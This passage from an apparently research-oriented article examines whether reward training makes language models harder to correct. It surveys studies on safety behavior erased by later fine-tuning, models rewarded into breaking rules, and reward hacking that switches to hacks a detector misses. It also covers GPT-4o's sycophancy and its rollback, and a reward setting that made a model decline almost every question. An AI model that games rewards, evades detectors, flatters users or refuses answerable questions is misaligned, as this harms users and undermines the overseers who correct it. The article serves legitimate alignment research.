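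Each rare success makes asking more likely. If each one doubled the probability, asking would become common after about 2,500 groups, or 20,000 answers. If each one raised it by 10%, that would take about 13,750 groups, or 110,000 answers. Other rewards in the same run might lower the probability in the meantime.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a written demonstration avoids the wait for the model to produce the wanted answer itself. If we treat that answer $y$ as a single option with its own logit, reinforcement learning moves the logit by $\eta\,\pi(y)A(y)$ per step on average, by the policy-gradient formula from the section on entropy collapse. SFT moves it by $\eta\,(1-\pi(y))$, which is largest when the answer is rare. At a probability of 0.0001 and an advantage of 1, SFT moves the logit about 10,000 times as far per step. With a learning rate of 0.1, roughly 100 steps of SFT would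 raise the answer's probability to about one half. Real answers consist of many tokens that share weights, so the actual numbers would differ.

An August 2026 study tested how much the starting probability matters. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. They started from the unmodified model, from a version that had first seen demonstrations of the quotation, and from a version that they had fine-tuned to avoid it. The table shows how often each produced the quotation before and after reinforcement learning:

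| Model | Unmodified | Demonstrations first | Suppression first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

Reinforcement learning never recovered the suppressed quotation. Each figure comes from 10,000 samples, so a result of 0.00% means the true rate was probably below 0.03%.

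Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a competition mathematics problem and added a reward that gave partial credit for five intermediate results. The unmodified model solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with an all-or-nothing reward, and 92.2% after training with partial credit. The suppressed model stayed at 0% with both rewards, but its average reward with partial credit rose to about 0.6, so it was relearning some of the steps.

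That climb suggests that the suppressed model's network could still learn. However, Clay and colleagues gave demonstrations only to the unmodified models, so their results don't show whether demonstrations would restore a suppressed behavior, which is what a developer would most want to know. The researchers also suppressed the answers by training directly against them, and ordinary reward training may reduce a behavior less thoroughly.

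The second premise is therefore partly right, but for a different reason. Long reward training can make a later reward ineffective even when the network's plasticity is intact. The model that failed to learn search queries after mathematics training may be an example. Developers can often work around this problem by writing demonstrations or rewarding partial progress, if they know which behavior is missing.

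### Good behavior that is too easy to overwrite

If reward training made models rigid, their good behavior should also be hard to dislodge. In practice, even harmless training can weaken it. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two models on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from a set of ordinary instructions. They then measured how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded:

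| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients tended to have very short answers, unlike the models' usual long ones. Leaving out such examples prevented much of the damage.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* that later harmless SFT could erase an alignment behavior that a 32-billion-parameter model had learned, without harming its capabilities. A developer could easily miss this kind of loss. The behavior lasted better if the alignment training had also included ordinary answers written by the model.

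Reward can also overwrite good behavior. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model a written set of rules, then rewarded it for breaking some of them. The model learned to break the rules in both of the two experiments. The earlier training slowed this in one experiment, but it still took no more than 120 steps. Some effects of the earlier training survived on tasks unlike the rewarded ones.

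Kutasov and colleagues found longer-lasting improvements from training on documents about Claude's principles, which persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence on such training as mixed, because in another study the effects tended to disappear when the model learned to reason.

Some apparent relapses after corrective training are effects that further fine-tuning also has on uncorrected models. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), researchers trained models to stop following cues in their prompts, then fine-tuned them for 125 steps on harmless instructions. Cue following rose again whichever corrective method they had used, but it also rose in the original model, which had not been corrected. After they subtracted that rise, the relapse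 in the Gemma models was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

These results suggest too much plasticity rather than too little. A model that changes this easily should also be easy to correct, but the next round of training may undo the correction.

### Resisting a correction and rebounding from it

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that good behavior is easier to lose than to teach. They attribute this to a property they call elasticity, which consists of resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior, which makes a correction harder to teach. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return quickly to its pretrained behavior when someone trains it in the opposite direction, which makes a correction harder to keep.

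Their theory compares a model to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one. The stiffness of each spring corresponds to the size of a dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$:

$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\mathcal{P}_{\theta} \,\|\, \mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{D}_i}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the same for every dataset, and $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is how much further the model has moved from the data in $\mathcal{D}_i$. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, a little more training moves the model 1,000 times further from the alignment data than from the pretraining data. The derivation assumes the model learns all its data at once, so it leaves out the order of training. Alignment normally comes last, and later data may have more influence.

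To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different target answers, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier checkpoints' answers were easier to predict.

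To test rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe or positive examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe or negative ones. Models that had seen more of the safe or positive examples scored better before the second round of fine-tuning but worse after it. Their scores fell quickly at first and then leveled off, and Ji and colleagues attribute the quick fall to rebound and the leveling off to resistance. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

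Rebound differs from lost plasticity, because a model that rebounds still changes readily. Elasticity also pulls a model towards its pretrained behavior, so it might help developers remove unwanted behavior that reward training added. Ji and colleagues used only SFT, so this remains untested.

Later work suggests that rebound isn't specific to pretrained behavior. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a formula for how fine-tuning changes the probability $S$ of an aligned answer. In its simplest form, the rebound is

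$$-S\,C^{+} + (1-S)\,C^{-}$$

where $C^{+}$ and $C^{-}$ measure how concentrated the model's probability is among aligned and misaligned answers. Each equals 1 when there is only one such answer. If both are 0.5, the rebound is −0.4 at $S = 0.9$ and +0.4 at $S = 0.1$, so strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models are both easier to reverse. The rebound also grows as the answers become more concentrated. A policy with low entropy could therefore be easier to change with SFT, even though it is harder to change with reward.

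Huang, Chen and Dong also found that a model which had lost its aligned behavior relearned it faster than it had first learned it, so the earlier training had made the correction easier. They used SFT with fairly short training, so a long run of reward training might have a different effect.

To look for effects of repeated reversals, Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also ran the opposite order. The results at first suggested a large change in plasticity, because the misaligned model recovered within 40 safe examples and then stayed aligned even when the researchers trained it on risky advice again.

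The safe answers turned out to be much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. Its apparent immunity had come from this superficial difference in the data, so the study gives no good evidence that three rounds of training made the model rigid. It also shows how easily such differences can distort an experiment on correction.

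### Noticing the problem and going back

The third premise is that developers can both notice problems and repair them, and they have more trouble noticing them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward probably weakened the main one, which had limited flattery. The company's test results looked good, but it had no release test for flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

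The repair was much quicker. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, recognized the problem by Sunday, and began a rollback to the previous version on Monday that took about 24 hours. Restoring an earlier checkpoint doesn't require the faulty model to learn anything, so it would work even if that model had lost all plasticity.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint discards anything useful the model has learned since, and it can't remove a fault the checkpoint already had. If the same reward training produces both a valuable skill and a loss of plasticity, developers could roll back, apply the correction and repeat the reward training, but the repeated training might overwrite the correction.

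Developers can also repair the current model. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, averaging an overtrained model's weights with those of its base model improved its later reinforcement learning. Another option is to freeze the old weights and train new ones. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), lists this among the main ways to add knowledge without overwriting what a model already knows, with the drawbacks of slightly slower answers and less sharing between tasks. Rao and colleagues used only such added weights, called adapters, to change their model's behavior in both directions. Adapters don't completely avoid plasticity loss, because their gradients still pass through the frozen network.

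Retraining cannot correct a fault that goes undetected. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes models that learned to exploit flaws in their reward, which is known as reward hacking. When the researchers penalized the hacks that their detector caught, the models changed their behavior, but they switched to hacks that the detector missed.

With better detection, the same approach can work. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned reward hacking during SFT. Penalizing hacks during reinforcement learning let its true performance recover and keep improving. Removing the hacking examples before SFT kept hacking near zero throughout the later reward training. Both methods require a way to tell real solutions from hacks.

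Rollback would be harder if models kept learning while people used them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that developers now usually freeze a model's weights before they test and release it. People then use the same version that was tested, and developers can replace it as a unit. If the weights changed with every conversation, the test results would gradually stop describing the current model. For example, a model might learn that users who object to a refusal are usually legitimate, and slowly refuse less often.

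Developers could still save regular copies, but they would have to work out when the fault began, and restoring an earlier copy would erase everything the model had learned since. Networks also lose plasticity most reliably when their data constantly changes. The argument about correction is therefore stronger for models that learn in deployment than for today's frozen ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limits on how far a model may drift before new tests, detailed logs of its updates, and separate components for stable and changing behavior. It regards none of these as fully developed.

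### A test that would settle the question

None of these studies measured whether correction becomes less effective as reward training continues. An experiment could do so directly:

1. Save checkpoints at intervals during a long reinforcement learning run, including one from before it starts.
2. Train a copy of each checkpoint on the same corrective demonstrations, with the same number of steps and a fresh optimizer.
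3. Measure how far the unwanted behavior falls, both on similar prompts and in situations that the demonstrations don't cover.
4. Give a second copy of each checkpoint a reward for the wanted behavior in place of the demonstrations.
5. Train the corrected copies on harmless data and measure how much of the correction remains.

If demonstrations became less effective at later checkpoints, the network would probably be losing plasticity. If demonstrations stayed effective but the reward did not, missing samples would be the more likely cause. If results were good in the first four steps but the model relapsed in the fifth, that would suggest rebound, although the researchers would have to subtract any change that the harmless data causes in an uncorrected model.

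Whether a model seems harder to correct after reward training could depend on the measure, because reward training may also make the unwanted behavior more common. Suppose that a correction reduces the behavior from 20% to 2% at an early checkpoint and from 60% to 10% at a later one. The later model still shows the behavior more often after the correction, but its rate has fallen by 50 percentage points, compared with 18 for the early model. Measured by odds, the two are about equally correctable, with the odds of the behavior falling by a factor of about 12 in the early model and 13.5 in the later one. Researchers would need to choose a measure in advance.

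They should also include a correction unrelated to the reward, such as a new formatting rule. If the later checkpoints were slow to learn only the correction that opposed the reward, the likely cause would be a stronger habit rather than a general loss of plasticity. Trying several learning rates would show whether the updates had merely become too small, and matching answer lengths would avoid the artifact that Rao and colleagues found.

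To find out whether reward is responsible, researchers would need a second run of the same length that trains on supplied answers instead of rewards. This run would be the main extra work, because developers already carry out long reward runs and save checkpoints, and the corrections could be short, since GPT-4o needed only 35 steps.

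## Whether reward training changes how models take correction in conversation

People mostly correct a deployed model in conversation. A user writes "no, the meeting is on Tuesday", and the model may or may not take this into account in its next reply. No weights change, so the network's plasticity doesn't determine whether the correction works, and a model that would respond well to retraining can still ignore a user's corrections.

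Reward training can change how a model's next answer depends on the conversation so far, in two opposite ways. When someone objects to an answer, a model rewarded for correct answers may repeat it even though it is wrong, while a model trained on human approval may abandon a correct answer.

### Repeating an answer after "try again"

In RLVR, a model usually gets one attempt at each problem, so the reward doesn't depend on how it would reply if someone objected to a wrong answer. But the same weights produce those replies, so training can change them by accident.

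Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after this kind of training. They measured how many of a model's answers over several turns differed from all its earlier ones:

| Model size | Algorithm | New answers before training | New answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | DAPO, a GRPO variant | 78.0% | 65.7% |
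| 7 billion | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| 1.5 billion | Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| 0.5 billion | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |

After the study's own single-turn training, the model gave the same answer five times in a row on about 70% of the problems it failed. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that reward training contributed to the repetition, although a trained model solves more problems on the first try, so the ones it has to retry may be harder.

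Liu, Wang and colleagues explain the repetition by low entropy. If a model draws two answers independently from the same distribution $q$, the probability that they match is

$$\sum_y q(y)^2 \geq e^{-H(q)}$$

If a model gives three possible answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two samples match 54% of the time and five samples all match 17% of the time. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, these figures rise to 90% and 77%.

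The calculation assumes that the objection doesn't affect the distribution, but that is what needs explaining. A model with almost no entropy could still never repeat itself if each "try again" moved nearly all the probability to a different answer. Low entropy makes repetition likely only when the objection doesn't change the distribution. The lack of reward for second attempts is a plausible reason why the objection would have no effect.

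### Training on several turns

The remedy that Liu, Wang and colleagues propose is to reward the whole exchange. After each wrong answer, the training program adds "try again" to the prompt and lets the model answer again, for up to five or ten turns. The reward is

$$\gamma^t - \lambda\left(1 - \frac{E}{T}\right)$$

where $t$ is the turn with the correct answer, $E$ is the number of different answers and $T$ is the number of turns. The first term is zero if the model never succeeds. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a correct answer earns 0.5 on the first turn and 0.125 on the third, before the penalty for repetition.

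A 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics this way solved 88.5% of test problems within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after single-turn training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same model scored 75.2% before any reward training, 66.8% after single-turn training on mathematics, and 85.2% after five-turn training. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeated an answer would need at most four attempts. The fall after single-turn training therefore probably reflects repetition as well as lost knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such fall.

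Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, object that this comparison gave the single-turn model five independent attempts, while the multi-turn model was shown its failures. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and tested the single-turn and multi-turn versions with feedback and on independent attempts, allowing eight attempts in each test. The versions did about equally well with feedback, but the multi-turn models did worse on independent attempts.

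However, they tested at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token, so eight independent attempts should be nearly identical. The single-turn model scored about the same with eight independent attempts as with eight rounds of feedback, which suggests that it rarely corrected a wrong answer after feedback. The multi-turn models started with lower scores but gained more from feedback. The results cast doubt on whether multi-turn training raises final accuracy, but they fit the claim that single-turn models revise poorly.

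Multi-turn training of this kind may also fail to teach the model to keep a correct answer when someone wrongly objects to it. The exchange ends as soon as the model is right, so "try again" always follows a wrong answer, and the training never includes a mistaken objection.

### Detailed feedback that still fails

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested much better feedback than a bare "try again". Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer and any available worked solution, explained the error without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times. The study covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and three Llama models on nine tasks.

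Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then leveled off below what a model would reach if it used all the feedback correctly. On the AIME mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short of that target. Better feedback helped. With explanations, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

Another model classified the errors that the two Claude versions still made after ten rounds. On four tasks, it attributed between 63% and 100% of them to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Some of this may be inability rather than resistance, since a model told which step of a hard problem is wrong may still be unable to fix it. But the models also got stuck on multiple-choice questions, often repeating the same one or two options. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those already tried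 improved the results but didn't close the gap.

*Feedback Friction* found no link between a model's confidence in its first answer and its eventual success, which counts somewhat against the low-entropy explanation. But it tested only fully trained assistants, so it can't show whether reward training caused the problem.

### Settling on an answer too early

Users often correct a model by supplying a missing detail. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user mentions only later that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

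Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was spread over several turns than when it was given all at once. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but their results varied much more between attempts. They tended to guess missing details, propose a full solution too soon, and keep relying on it after new information had made it wrong.

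Newer models still have this problem. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, with Grok 4.5 at 0.164. They then replayed the conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged". On tasks that a model either passes or fails, this fixed 51% of the failures but made 15% of the successes fail. A model's earlier replies therefore contribute to the problem, but they can also contain useful work, especially in coding.

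Models can respond poorly to correction even without reward training. *Feedback That Backfires*, a 2026 study of small language model agents, found that six models became more likely to repeat a command after seeing it fail, mainly because they copied text already in the transcript. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute models' worse performance in multi-turn conversations to misreading what the user wants rather than to a lack of ability.

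Reward can still make early answers more common. If a correct answer earns 1 and a request for more information earns 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of success is worth making. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, varied this incentive while training the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on conversations. In some conversations they withheld part of the problem and rewarded the model for declining to answer. The conversation score below is accuracy with gradual instructions as a percentage of accuracy with all the pieces at once:

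| Reinforcement learning | Conversation score | Unsolvable problems declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 23.0% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 64.3 | 17.4% |
| 10% of conversations reward declining | 71.9 | 68.4% |
| 50% of conversations reward declining | 27.4 | 92.8% |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model slightly better at using instructions given gradually, but also slightly more likely to answer when it couldn't know the answer. A small change to the reward reversed the second effect, but too large a change made the model decline to answer almost everything. The reward therefore at least partly determined how readily the model committed to an answer.

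### Giving in to a wrong correction

Sycophancy is the opposite failure, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong. Training on human approval could encourage it if people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, because the reward model would learn to score agreement highly and the language model would learn to agree.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, taken from different points in training. After a model had correctly answered a multiple-choice question, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept those they were most sure of. The trained assistants generally gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most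 sure of. When the user instead named a wrong option, the assistants switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases.

The change was already present after SFT, before training on preferences. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most often after SFT, and less often after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In the OLMo 2 family, the model gave in more often after every stage. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, and it isn't the only source. SFT examples in which an assistant apologizes and changes its answer could teach the same habit without any reward.

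A model can give in easily and still be bad at accepting correction. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, a 2026 study of a chemistry model, found that when told it was wrong, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers but fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. The damage was greatest after preference optimization.

### Changing only when the correction is right

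Repetition and sycophancy are both failures to distinguish good corrections from bad ones. A model takes correction well if it changes its answer when the correction is right and keeps it otherwise. Measuring only one of these failures can make a bad model look good, because a model can avoid sycophancy by never changing its answer, or repetition by always changing it.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, combines the two sides in a formula. If a model is right at first with probability $a$, abandons right answers at rate $k$ and corrects wrong ones at rate $c$, an objection changes its accuracy by

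$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

A 4-billion-parameter model started at 66% accuracy. After objections that gave no reason, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers ($c$) and changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones ($k$), which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. With the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 90%, the objections would lower accuracy by about 8 points. The net change depends on how hard the questions are, so test results have to include both rates.

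Those rates came from replies of up to 1,024 tokens. When Lee limited the replies to 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and objections no longer helped. Yao and colleagues had their models answer immediately with a letter, so their results may not apply to models that reason first.

A test also needs corrections backed by evidence, because training against sycophancy can make a model less likely to accept them. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained model gave in 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected itself 53.7 points less often when it was wrong and received a passage supporting the right answer. Training the model both to resist pressure and to accept evidence avoided this loss on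 that dataset. However, for each of the four models they tested, the two abilities did not improve together on at least one dataset.

Recent commercial models also show that resisting false claims and accepting valid corrections don't always go together. In *Geometric Parrots*, a 2026 study of models that answer questions about images, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in to false claims least often but also accepted the fewest valid corrections. Grok 4.6 gave in about as rarely and accepted many more valid corrections.

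A bad correction can also come with a convincing argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, a 2026 study of probability problems, found that wrong justifications written by another model reduced performance by 34%, while two other kinds of misleading suggestion reduced it by 11% and 7%. A full test would therefore cover at least these cases:

| What the user offers | If the first answer is right | If the first answer is wrong |
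|---|---|---|
| An objection without a reason | Keep it | Check it, and change it if the check fails |
| Sound evidence | Keep it | Change to the right answer |
| A persuasive but false argument | Keep it | Reject the argument |

The test would also need a neutral follow-up such as "please give your final answer", because models sometimes change their answers even when no one objects. Researchers would have to give the same test to a model just before and just after reward training, with enough room to reason, to find out what the training does. Liu, Wang and colleagues made this before-and-after comparison for repetition, and Li, Chen and colleagues made it for premature answers, but neither study measured whether the trained models kept correct answers when a user wrongly objected. Yao and colleagues tracked sycophancy through training, but their stages mix reward with imitation and preference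 data. The evidence therefore shows that single-turn reward can make a model repeat itself more, but it doesn't show whether that reward makes the model worse at telling good corrections from bad ones.
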